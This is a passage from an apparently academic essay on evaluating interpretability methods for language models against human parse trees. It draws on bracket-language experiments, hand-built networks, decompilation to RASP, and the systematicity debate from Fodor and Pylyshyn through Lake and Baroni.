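| "very", "good" | 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 1 |
| "not", "very" | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | −1.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1.5 |

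An easy way to turn these numbers into a tree is to merge the adjacent pair with the stronger interaction, ignoring the sign, and then add the remaining word. This gives [not [very good]] for model A and [[not very] good] for model B.

Suppose the annotators chose [not [very good]]. Model A's explanation then passes and model B's fails, even though the same procedure correctly identified the interactions in both models. A method that copied the annotators' parse would pass on both.

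The choice of baseline matters here because the models differ only in how they respond when "good" is missing. A method that replaced "good" with another adjective instead of a blank filler would never test the models on the bare fragment "not very", so it could not distinguish them. A defender of the human parse might reasonably object to blank fillers, since hardly anyone writes a review that says only "not very" and the model's reaction to such odd input is an accident. But the tree for model A depends on the same fragment, so discarding it removes the evidence for both trees.

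The score also depends on how interaction is defined. If the third word stays in place instead, "not" and "very" interact at −2 in both models, while "very" and "good" interact at −1 in model A and 0.5 in model B. Both models then get the tree [[not very] good], so the explanation of model A also fails to match the annotators' parse. Both definitions are valid, but they measure different properties of the same model, and we can't use the annotators' parse to decide which property an explanation should report.

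### Testing explanations on brackets

With a real language model, nobody has a formula to check the explanation against. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, therefore used artificial languages with known grammars. They trained small networks to tell grammatical strings from strings with one error until the networks classified every training and test string correctly. They assumed that such a model "must rely solely on the grammatical rules", so a faithful explanation should reveal those rules.

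One of the languages was Dyck-2, which consists of properly nested brackets of two types, such as "([])" but not "([)]". Researchers often use Dyck languages to study grammar because nested brackets resemble clauses inside clauses. Jumelet and Zuidema generated 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets and made the ill-formed ones by changing one bracket into any other. They report results for a one-layer LSTM and say that transformers behaved similarly.

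In Dyck-2, every bracket has a partner, so an explanation should show a strong interaction between the two. The Average Relative Rank measures this. For each bracket, it ranks the other brackets by how strongly they interact with it and records the partner's position, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. The score is the average of these positions, and random interactions score about 0.5.

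The simplest method tested, Group Ablation, replaces both brackets of a pair and records how much the output changes. It does not subtract each bracket's separate effect, so it measures their joint effect rather than their interaction in the strict sense. Its score depended heavily on the replacement. It scored 0.68 with a vector of zeros and 0.94 with brackets sampled jointly from the training strings. When each bracket was swapped for its counterpart of the other type, such as "[" for "(", it scored a perfect 1.00.

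No replacement was best for every method, even in a much simpler language where a string is well formed if its first two symbols are the same and the remaining symbols are random. Group Ablation scored 1.00 with replacements from well-formed strings but only 0.53 with replacements from ill-formed ones, while Archipelago scored 0.24 and 1.00, respectively. In this language, a low score is convincing evidence against an explanation, because a perfectly accurate model can only tell well-formed strings from ill-formed ones by comparing the first two symbols.

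### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the same methods to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The sentences came from CoLA, in which the unacceptable ones have grammatical or semantic errors. An automatic parser supplied a dependency tree for each sentence, and the Average Relative Rank now measured how strongly each word interacted with its head.

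The Shapley interaction index in the table below averages an interaction over many combinations of present and absent words.

| Method and replacement | Brackets (LSTM) | English (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation, zeros | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Group Ablation, jointly sampled | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index, zeros | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Shapley interaction index, jointly sampled | 0.92 | 0.70 |

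Joint sampling was far better than zeros on brackets, but it was worse on English, where Group Ablation fell to chance level.

Jumelet and Zuidema suggest two possible explanations. Results on artificial languages may not carry over to English, so a method that is faithful on brackets may not be faithful on RoBERTa. Alternatively, the results may carry over, and RoBERTa may use dependency structure less than one might expect.

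Which explanation to believe depends on whether the bracket results carry over to RoBERTa. If they do, joint sampling is more reliable. The 0.49 would then mean that the word pairs with the greatest joint effect on RoBERTa have no particular connection to the dependency tree, and the 0.70 from zeros would be misleadingly high. If they do not, zeros may be the better replacement for RoBERTa, and the 0.49 may only reflect a failure of joint sampling.

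A high score does not show that the explanation is faithful, because the score depends on both how faithful the method is and how closely RoBERTa follows the tree, and neither is known. An unreliable method applied to a model that follows the tree closely could score the same as a perfect method applied to a model that follows it loosely.

Jumelet and Zuidema warn against strong claims about faithfulness in English, but they also take the high scores for zeros as a sign that zeros are a better neutral value for RoBERTa. This follows only if RoBERTa's interactions match the dependency tree, which is the point in dispute. They also checked whether a sentence's Average Relative Rank correlated with RoBERTa's judgement of its acceptability. The correlation was just 0.14, which they interpret as meaning that the extracted structure only partly drives those judgements.

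Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), describes the problem more generally. When a method finds no evidence that a model has learned a construction, the model may not have learned it, the method may have missed it, or the assumption that fluent English requires it may be wrong. Looking back, Jumelet writes that relying on feature interactions to extract structure "may have been suboptimal", because tools that examine a model's components directly have since improved.

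Even the scores well above 0.5 may have little to do with grammar. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions in BERT and GPT-2 and found that distance was the dominant factor, with closer words interacting more strongly. A word's head is often right next to it, so ranking words by closeness alone can score well. On "I mixed the sugar into the butter", an example from Jumelet and Zuidema, such a ranking gets an Average Relative Rank of about 0.72 if ties are split evenly, which is in the same range as the better RoBERTa scores. Group Ablation with padding as the replacement scored 0.93 on this sentence, but the sentence was chosen as an example of a high score.

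The distance between two words in a sentence explains only part of how strongly they interact. When Singhvi and colleagues compared only pairs of words the same distance apart, words that were closer in the dependency tree still tended to interact more strongly, especially in BERT. This is better evidence of a link with grammar than a comparison with chance, because it controls for distance, the most obvious alternative explanation.

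Researchers still use human-chosen word pairs with newer models. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) measures interactions in eight Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan guest. The paper measures how many human-annotated pairs appear among the model's strongest interactions. It uses this measure only to summarize illustrative examples, but a low value would again be ambiguous, because the method might have missed the connection between "vegan" and "honey butter", or the model might have reached its answer another way.

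### Does perfect accuracy reveal the rules?

The bracket experiments may not avoid this ambiguity, because a model can be perfectly accurate on the Dyck-2 test strings without having learned the rules. Changing one bracket in a well-formed string always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one type. A network could therefore reach 100% by counting each type, without tracking which brackets match. It would wrongly accept "([)]", but the test set contains no strings like that.

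The result with swapped brackets does rule out pure counting. Suppose a network outputs 1 when it accepts a string and 0 when it rejects it. We can then measure how the first bracket in "()()" interacts with each of the two closing brackets. As before, the interaction for a pair of brackets is the output for the original string, minus the two outputs with only one of the pair swapped, plus the output with both swapped.

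| Brackets swapped | Resulting string | Correct recognizer | Counting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bracket and its partner | "[]()" | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
| First bracket and the last bracket | "[)(]" | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 |

A network that only counts cannot distinguish the partner from the other closing bracket, so it could not reach 1.00. The LSTM did reach 1.00, so it must have done more than count.

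But the same arithmetic shows that we can learn little about the inside of the network from the perfect score. Any network that accepts exactly the well-formed strings would produce the values in the third column, however it reached its decisions. Although the task requires the output to depend on whether partners match, it does not require the network to represent a pair of brackets, or the string between them, as a unit.

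Model A from the earlier example can also be implemented in more than one way. One network might compute g(1 + v) and then multiply by (1 − 2n), which amounts to building "very good" before adding "not". Another might compute (1 + v)(1 − 2n) and then multiply by g, building "not very" first. Since the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, the two networks give the same output for every phrase and fragment. No method that only changes the input and reads the output can tell them apart.

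Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied how much trained networks differ internally in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. The textbook way to process nested brackets is to keep a stack, a list where each opening bracket is added to the end and removed when its partner arrives. The last item is therefore always the bracket to close next. Earlier researchers had found transformers whose attention, the weights a position uses to mix in information from other positions, focused on the last unclosed bracket, as one would expect if they were using a stack.

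Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. They trained each design from 40 random starting points and compared the attention patterns on one string. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on the design, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It was only 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to supply just the type and depth of each bracket.

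They also proved why so many patterns work. For a two-layer transformer with such a fixed first layer to predict correctly at any length, the contributions of two matching brackets must cancel. The proof inserts more and more copies of a matched pair into a string. If the contributions didn't cancel, they would eventually outweigh everything else, and the network could no longer identify the bracket that still needs closing. Many attention patterns allow this cancellation. Even uniform attention, which gives every earlier bracket the same weight, can solve the task, and networks restricted to it exceeded 99% accuracy in practice.

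Networks with different attention patterns can still use the same algorithm, because other parts of a network can compensate. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that inspect one component at a time, so their criticism doesn't apply to feature interactions, which depend on the whole network. But their results do undermine the inference from correct answers to a particular way of parsing. Their networks were highly accurate on strings of familiar length but much worse on strings about 16 times as long as the training strings, and they conclude that training had not produced the correct parsing algorithm.

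The ambiguity can persist even when researchers examine a network's internals. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several subnetworks could reproduce the same behaviour, and several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network.

### Models with a known mechanism

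Another way to obtain a correct answer is to build the model by hand. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs directly instead of training them. Two of them do the same task, deciding without error whether a string contains "a" followed at some point by "b", or one of three similar pairs of letters. One counts letters and completed pairs. The other simulates an automaton, which changes state as it reads and remembers only its current state.

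Hao found very different heat maps for the two networks, even though they classify every string identically. To compare the heat maps numerically, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until the string no longer contained any of the pairs. A good explanation should require few removals.

| Method | Share of string removed, counting network | Share of string removed, automaton network |
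|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random removal | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did hardly better than chance on the other. The method tracks how the output changes along a path of vectors from zero to the real input. Most of these vectors do not correspond to any letter, so two networks can give the same output for every string and still differ along the path.

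Occlusion has a different problem with the automaton network. It replaces a letter with zeros, which are supposed to be neutral but happen to reset this network to its starting state, erasing its memory of everything before that letter. Only someone who knows how the network works would see this in the heat map.

However, Hao's expected answers came from the task, and they can conflict with the mechanism. In the counting network, LRP gave no credit to the "a" in a pair such as "a…b". Hao counts this as a failure but explains that the "a" does not itself increase the count of completed pairs, which determines the output. The heat map therefore captured part of how the network works, but it was not fully faithful because it missed that the "b" would not have completed a pair without the "a". We can see both points because we know the mechanism, and a pass or fail against the expected letters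 would not have shown them.

Even a complete formula does not always determine the correct attribution, because the answer can also depend on which baseline someone chooses to compare the inputs with. *XAI-Units* (2025), a more recent collection of hand-built test models, includes one in which a switch decides which of two weights multiplies a number. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3, the number is 2 and the switch is on, which selects the weight 3, so the output is 6. The benchmark uses a baseline of zero, which means the switch is off. Turning the switch off lowers the output to 2, so the switch gets an attribution of 4. If the baseline had the switch on, setting the switch to its baseline value would not change the output, and its attribution would be 0.

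Hand-built networks may also differ from trained ones in ways that affect explanations. Hao's, for example, had extreme weights that reduced many gradients to zero. InterpBench, a newer benchmark, is meant to narrow this gap. Its developers start from a program in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They convert the program into a transformer's weights, then train another transformer to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still uses models of this kind to test methods that locate circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour), on the grounds that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

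In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, extracting programs from transformers they had trained in the ordinary way. Their method rewrites the whole network as a very long program and deletes whatever has little causal effect. It accepts the shortened program if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. For one network, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, the method reduced a program of more than 16 million lines to three lines.

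One of their transformers learned a Dyck language with one type of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. The extracted program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far, without ever linking a bracket to its partner. It does this with uniform attention, giving equal weight to every symbol so far, which Wen and colleagues had shown to be sufficient. It allows a closing bracket if there are more opening ones, and it allows the string to end if the numbers are equal.

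Counting is a correct solution when there is only one type of bracket. But the usual grammar for this language generates brackets in pairs, so a benchmark based on that grammar would require an explanation to connect each bracket to its partner. The benchmark would mark the extracted program as wrong, even though the program came from the network's weights and reproduces the network's behaviour. This is an example, from a trained transformer, of the bottom row of the four cases.

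The extraction succeeded for 9 of the 14 formal languages on which the transformers could handle strings longer than those in training, and for none of the three on which they could not. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, because its training data are so varied, though it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

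## Does systematic language use require human-like constituents?

Brackets are far simpler than English, so a network that handles them by counting may be a poor guide to how language models handle sentences. An old argument also holds that language is a special case, and that anything that uses it as systematically as people do must build its sentences out of constituents. If that is right, benchmark designers have good reason to expect constituents in a capable language model.

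### The argument from systematicity

The argument comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which compares two theories of how human minds work. On the Classical theory, thinking means manipulating symbols, and complex symbols contain simpler ones as parts. On the connectionist theory, the mind is a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another.

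Classical and connectionist machines infer "A" from "A and B" in different ways. A Classical machine writes "A&B" on a tape, and this expression physically contains "A". A single rule, which copies the first half of any expression of the form P&Q, covers this inference and all others like it. In a connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. Neither node is part of the other. To get from "C and D" to "C", the network needs a separate connection between two more nodes.

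Fodor and Pylyshyn begin by observing that abilities come in linked sets. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say one can always say the other. Vocabulary has no such links, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".

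Shared constituents would explain this. Suppose English allows sentences made of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Then anyone who has mastered the pattern can use both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". The words also have to keep roughly the same meaning in both sentences, so idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are exceptions.

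The last step in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is that a network able to represent "John loves the girl" need not be able to represent "the girl loves John". It might represent the first sentence with three active features: "John as lover", "loves" and "the girl as loved one". "John as lover" and "John as loved one" would then be separate features with nothing in common, so a network could have one and lack the other. Its designers can include both, but nothing about networks in general requires them to. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

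Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could be systematic by implementing a Classical system, much as electronic circuits implement a computer program. They thought this was the most promising use for connectionist models. So even on their view, a language model may have constituents. But these would belong to a higher level of description than the model's individual units, and someone might describe the units correctly without mentioning the constituents.

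### Constituents spread across a vector

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, replied by showing how a network could represent a structured sentence without giving each constituent its own place. A sentence has roles, such as the lover and the loved one, and fillers, such as John and Mary, each represented by a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives their tensor product (written ⊗). It then adds the tensor products for all the roles.

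Here is a small example with invented numbers. It leaves out the verb, which would need a role of its own.

```
John = (1, 2)        lover = (1,  1)
Mary = (3, 1)        loved = (1, −1)

John ⊗ lover     = (1,  1, 2,  2)
Mary ⊗ loved     = (3, −3, 1, −1)
John loves Mary  = (4, −2, 3,  1)

Mary ⊗ lover     = (3,  3, 1,  1)
John ⊗ loved     = (1, −1, 2, −2)
Mary loves John  = (4,  2, 3, −1)
```

If the network only added the vectors for John and Mary, it would get (4, 3) for both sentences and could not tell who loves whom. With roles, the sentences have different vectors, and the network can recover the fillers exactly. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", it multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover vector and adds: 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Halving (2, 4) gives (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with the loved vector give (3, 1), the vector for Mary.

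In the written sentence "John loves Mary", we can erase the word "John" without changing the rest. In the vector (4, −2, 3, 1), every number depends on both people. If we set the third number to zero and extract the fillers again, John comes out as (1, 0.5) and Mary as (3, −0.5), so both are damaged. An explanation method that switches off one unit at a time would therefore reveal no unit for John, even though the network represents him.

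Critics did not accept these as real constituents. Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). A central objection from the Classical side was that constituents are supposed to cause a system's behaviour, and they can't do so unless they are physically present as parts. But changing John's vector does change the output of the extraction step above. For explaining a model, whether later steps use a constituent seems more important than whether it has a separate location.

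Smolensky also denied that this merely implemented a symbolic system. He proposed that later processing would work on all the numbers at once and satisfy many soft constraints, instead of applying symbolic rules one after another. If so, a tree would often usefully describe the information in the network but only approximately describe what the network does with it.

A network that binds fillers to roles in this way can represent "Mary loves John" if it can represent "John loves Mary". However, Smolensky built the binding operation into the network, and a transformer has to learn any such operation from text. Vegner and colleagues point to studies that found large language models using "binding vectors" to keep track of which things belong together. They add that the subjects and objects in the test sentences could not be swapped, so the studies did not test systematicity.

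### Compositional but not systematic

Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, agreed that connectionism has no explanation of systematicity, but held the Classical theory to the same standard and found that it fails too. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, describe Aizawa's counterexample. A machine builds sentences from separate symbols for John, Mary, Jane and a few verbs. Its program lets it write these sentences but not their reversals:

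| The machine can write | The machine cannot write |
|---|---|
| John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
| John loves Jane | Jane loves John |
| Mary loves Jane | Jane loves Mary |

The machine is compositional, but it can represent John's loving Mary without being able to represent Mary's loving John. To get systematicity, a Classical theorist has to add that any name can go in either position. Aizawa compares this to a case from astronomy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could explain why Mercury and Venus always appear near the Sun, but only with an extra assumption that tied their motions to it. In Copernicus's system, the same fact follows from the planets' orbits around the Sun.

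A defender can reply that the extra assumption is natural. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) say in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that symbolic systems are systematic "by default", because a grammar with gaps needs more complicated rules than one without. There is also some evidence that the assumption is true of people. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite Steven Pinker's finding that children never go through a stage of treating subject and object noun phrases differently.

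The Classical explanation of systematic language use is attractive for people but harder to apply to a trained network. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit its data, and nothing guarantees that the result corresponds to the simplest grammar. Even if a network has constituents, we still need to check whether it can use each one in every position where it belongs.

### A language of four sentences

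The opposite inference, from systematic behaviour to constituents, has a simpler problem, which is that a system can behave systematically without constituents. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a is John, b is Mary and R is "loves", then aRb is "John loves Mary". A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly, and so does a system that stores "John", "Mary" and "loves" and combines them. Goodale and Mascarenhas say the table is probably the most efficient way to implement such a small language.

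*Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (Aizawa, 2020) considers an agent with one unstructured symbol for each of four thoughts: "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John", "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". This agent would give the same answers as one that builds the thoughts from parts, but damage would affect the two differently. If the first agent lost its symbol for "John loves Mary", it would still have the other three thoughts. If the second lost its symbol for John, it would have only "Mary loves Mary" left. A researcher therefore has to change something inside the agents to tell them apart.

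Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why human minds always have all four thoughts and never just one or two. A list doesn't explain this, since a list could just as easily have three entries. Their argument is about what best explains a pattern across many minds. It was not meant for inferring the structure of one system from its correct answers, which is how a benchmark would have to use it.

A natural language has too many sentences for a lookup table, so a large model must reuse pieces across sentences. But those pieces could differ from a linguist's constituents. For example, the model could have separate features for "John as lover" and "John as loved one".

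### How much systematicity does a test require?

For a test to say anything about constituents, it has to contain sentences that a system without them would get wrong. Vegner and colleagues sort tests by three levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994:

- Weak systematicity means handling new combinations of words, as long as each word has appeared in the same grammatical position before. A learner that has seen "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should handle "Mary loves John".
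- Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences that contain other clauses. A learner might have to handle "Jim knows that Mary loves John" after seeing similar embedded clauses and seeing each word in the relevant position.
- Strong systematicity also covers words in positions where they have never appeared. After seeing "Jim" only as a subject, the learner can use "Jim" as an object.

A network with separate features for each word in each position could pass a weak test by combining "Mary as lover" and "John as loved one", learned from different training sentences. On a strong test, it would lack the feature for "Jim as loved one" because Jim never appeared in that position during training. Passing the strong test is therefore some evidence that a network connects a word's uses in different positions, though it does not show which grammatical tree the network uses.

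Vegner and colleagues find that many popular tests require less than strong systematicity. In SCAN, which seems demanding, a model must turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, but later researchers argued that simple tricks were enough to do well. In COGS, a model must produce the logical form of English sentences, and its score depends partly on the output format. The same models did much better on new sentence structures in a revised version that changed details of the format but not the meanings.

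This is why Vegner and colleagues separate behavioural systematicity, which shows in a model's answers, from representational systematicity, which is a property of its internal representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most benchmarks measure behaviour. What the behaviour says about the representations depends on the test:

| Test and result | What follows about the model's representations |
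|---|---|
| The test has shortcuts | Nothing, whether the model passes or fails |
| The test requires systematicity and the model passes | Systematic representations, if Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, but researchers need to look inside to confirm it |
| The test requires systematicity and the model fails | Either the model has no systematic representations or it has them and does not use them |

Vegner and colleagues observed the last possibility in a transformer that had to recombine several hidden variables. Researchers could decode the variables from its activations, but the model did not use them on combinations unlike those in training, and it failed on those combinations.

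A strong test also requires knowing the model's training data. Large language models are trained on so much text that outsiders can rarely be sure a word never appeared in a given position. Vegner and colleagues therefore suggest limiting claims about strong systematicity to models that researchers train themselves.

### A transformer trained to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained such a model and presented it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They first tested people. Twenty-five participants learned a tiny language in which some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and three others stood for rules. With English names in place of the nonsense words, the rules were:

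| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| thrice | Repeats the colour before it three times | "red thrice" → red red red |
| surround | Puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | "green surround red" → green red green |
| after | Swaps the results on either side of it | "red after blue" → blue red |

The participants saw 14 examples and then translated ten new instructions, some of which combined several rules. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. When the answer was longer than any they had seen, this fell to 72.5%.

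The model was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Lake and Baroni trained it by meta-learning, in which a model practices on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Each of the 100,000 training episodes had its own randomly generated grammar, with a few examples and some new instructions to translate. The weights stayed fixed after training, so the model had to work out the rules from examples included in the same input as the new instruction.

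On the task that people had done, the model from the best training run got every answer right when it gave its most probable response. When Lake and Baroni sampled responses according to the model's probabilities, 82.4% were correct, close to the human figure, and 77.8% were correct for longer answers. The model also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because its training data included such mistakes at roughly the human rate.

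Meta-learning helped on existing benchmarks too. In one part of SCAN, a model sees "jump" only on its own and then has to use it in longer commands. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, compared with 0.22% after meta-learning. But on the parts of SCAN and COGS that require longer outputs or new sentence structures, the error rate was still 100% after meta-learning. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their method does not automatically handle kinds of generalization the model has not practised.

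Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the model that Lake and Baroni trained only on correct answers. They kept the original examples and generated 100 new instructions, then tried each instruction with every assignment of words to colours. The model was always right on 51, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

They examined one instruction of the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where the examples had shown "blue" only on its own. The correct answer is blue blue blue red blue red. The model gave it for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if we also accept another possible reading of the instruction. At Lake's suggestion, they shuffled the examples, which raised these figures to 64% and 86%. That answers part of the criticism, but the order of the examples should not have mattered.

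Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the model did well on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs by a single word. They compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair because when every colour is blue, the correct answer is six blues, and a model can get it right without putting anything in the right order.

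Other results are harder to explain away. In the original order, the model was right 62% of the time when green was the colour shown only on its own, but only 16% of the time when it was yellow. A system that had learned the rules would do equally well with either colour. Goodale and Mascarenhas also replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. The training grammars included only rules with outputs of two to eight circles, and the model could not learn to produce a colour nine times, or even just once. When they trained a new model without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn those either, although it had seen shorter and longer ones.

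They did not give the new instructions to people, so we don't know how many of them people would get wrong. They are surely right that people would have no special trouble with yellow or the number four. But they also claim that current neural networks with generic architectures do not behave systematically, and a small transformer from 2023 is weak evidence for such a broad claim. They add that GPT-4 got 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but GPT-4 is also from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then.

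*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst et al., 2025) raises the possibility that Lake and Baroni's model had partly memorized its training tasks. Of the 200 grammars held back for validation, 179 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, apart from the names of the words and colours. Woydt and colleagues also ran the model ten times on each test question. In its three worst episodes, it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst, it kept confusing a word for "twice" with a word for "thrice".

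These three episodes are the worst of many, so they are not typical. The model was also a different version from the one Goodale and Mascarenhas tested. Lake and Baroni had apparently trained this version to make human-like mistakes, so some errors were to be expected, although 41% is far below the human average on the original task. Woydt and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to claim systematicity should either examine a model's internal representations or test its behaviour much more thoroughly on unfamiliar tasks.

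### What this means for annotated trees

Lake and Baroni may be right that training can make an ordinary transformer systematic, but they tested the model's answers and did not examine how it represents an instruction. Their results therefore don't justify designing a benchmark around one internal structure rather than another. The model might build "red surround blue" as a unit before it applies "after", or it might work out the position of each circle in some other way.

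If the critics are right, the case for annotated structure is even weaker, at least for this model. With the examples in their original order, the model's answer to "red surround blue after blue thrice" was one that no reading of the grammar allows in about 30% of the assignments. An explanation that grouped the words exactly as the grammar does could not fully account for those answers. It might still get full marks on a benchmark based on the grammar, where an explanation that revealed the model's odd treatment of yellow would get none.

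On Smolensky's view, constituents are spread across a vector, so there is little reason to expect each one to have its own units. Researchers could instead test whether the fillers can be recovered from the vector and whether the model uses them. They would also have to choose the roles. The example above used "lover" and "loved", but "first noun" and "second noun", or positions in a tree, would also distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

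Fodor and Pylyshyn's view offers the most support for human structure, because it makes constituents the best explanation of systematic thought. But it concerns the structure of thoughts, and they leave open how compositional English itself is. Nor does it tell us which constituents to expect. Here are three ways to group the words of one sentence:

```
[John loves Mary]
[John [loves Mary]]
[[John loves] Mary]
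```

"John loves Mary" can be divided into a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase, as in Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example, or "loves Mary" can be grouped as a verb phrase, as in the Penn Treebank. Both groupings explain systematicity equally well, as long as "John" and "Mary" can trade places. Goodale and Mascarenhas also use no verb phrase when they write "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), a relation between three people. Their analysis and Fodor and Pylyshyn's would both score lower on a benchmark that required a verb phrase.

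More data about which abilities go together would narrow the choice of constituents. For example, speakers can replace "loves Mary" with "sleeps", which is a reason to treat "loves Mary" as a unit. But like other tests for constituents, this is evidence about English, not about how a model combines words.

An evaluator who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument could reasonably expect a systematic model to use the same representation of John in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". This is a much weaker requirement than having a syntax tree that matches the human one. Researchers can test for a shared representation by changing it and checking whether the model's answers about both sentences change accordingly.

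## Do people themselves compose along the annotated tree?

Treebank trees may not fully match how people compose sentences, even though Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument for compositional structure was about human minds rather than language models. Linguists draw different trees for the same sentence, and experiments suggest that people also use groups of words that these trees leave out.

### One sentence under three schemes

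Universal Dependencies has a sister scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018), in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, proposed as an alternative. The two schemes analyse "The boy has talked to Mary" as follows:

| Word | Head under Universal Dependencies | Head under SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | boy | boy |
| boy | talked | has |
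| has | talked | none (top of the tree) |
| talked | none (top of the tree) | has |
| to | Mary | talked |
| Mary | talked | to |

Only "The" has the same head in both trees. The link between "has" and "talked" reverses direction, as does the link between "to" and "Mary". The subject, "boy", attaches to the main verb "talked" in the first tree and to the auxiliary "has" in the second.

Universal Dependencies makes content words the heads because they vary less between languages than function words such as "has" and "to". This choice makes treebanks easier to compare across languages, but it is not a claim about how English speakers combine words. In Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), the head is instead the word that determines where a phrase can occur. "Mary slept" is grammatical and "To Mary slept" is not, so "Mary" cannot be the head of "to Mary".

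A constituency tree in the style of the Penn Treebank looks like this:

```
(S
  (NP The boy)
  (VP has
      (VP talked
          (PP to
              (NP Mary)))))
```

To compare it with the dependency trees, we can count each word together with everything below it as a group.

| Group | Constituency tree | Universal Dependencies | SUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy" | yes | yes | yes |
| "to Mary" | yes | yes | yes |
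| "talked to Mary" | yes | no | yes |
| "has talked to Mary" | yes | no | no |

The choice of scheme can change an explanation's score. Suppose a model links "boy" strongly to "has", perhaps because "boys" would require "have", and an explanation reports this correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema's test for English checks whether each word interacts strongly with its head. The explanation would score well on "boy" under SUD and badly under Universal Dependencies.

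According to SUD's guide, software can convert either kind of tree into the other with almost no loss, so both contain nearly the same information. A defender of treebanks could therefore argue that the schemes do not disagree about the sentence. But if a benchmark compares links, its scores still depend on how a scheme displays that information.

Some choices remain open even within a scheme. Gerdes and colleagues made nouns the heads of determiners, so "boy" is the head of "The" in "The boy", but they acknowledged that another school of syntax does the reverse. *Function Dependents in UD v2*, a set of early working notes for the second version of Universal Dependencies, mentions "a lot of variation" in how treebanks treated auxiliaries and similar words, and predicts lasting difficulties because some verbs are only partly auxiliaries. According to the project's guide to syntax, not every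 grammatical relation fits a link between a head and a dependent.

### People do use hierarchy

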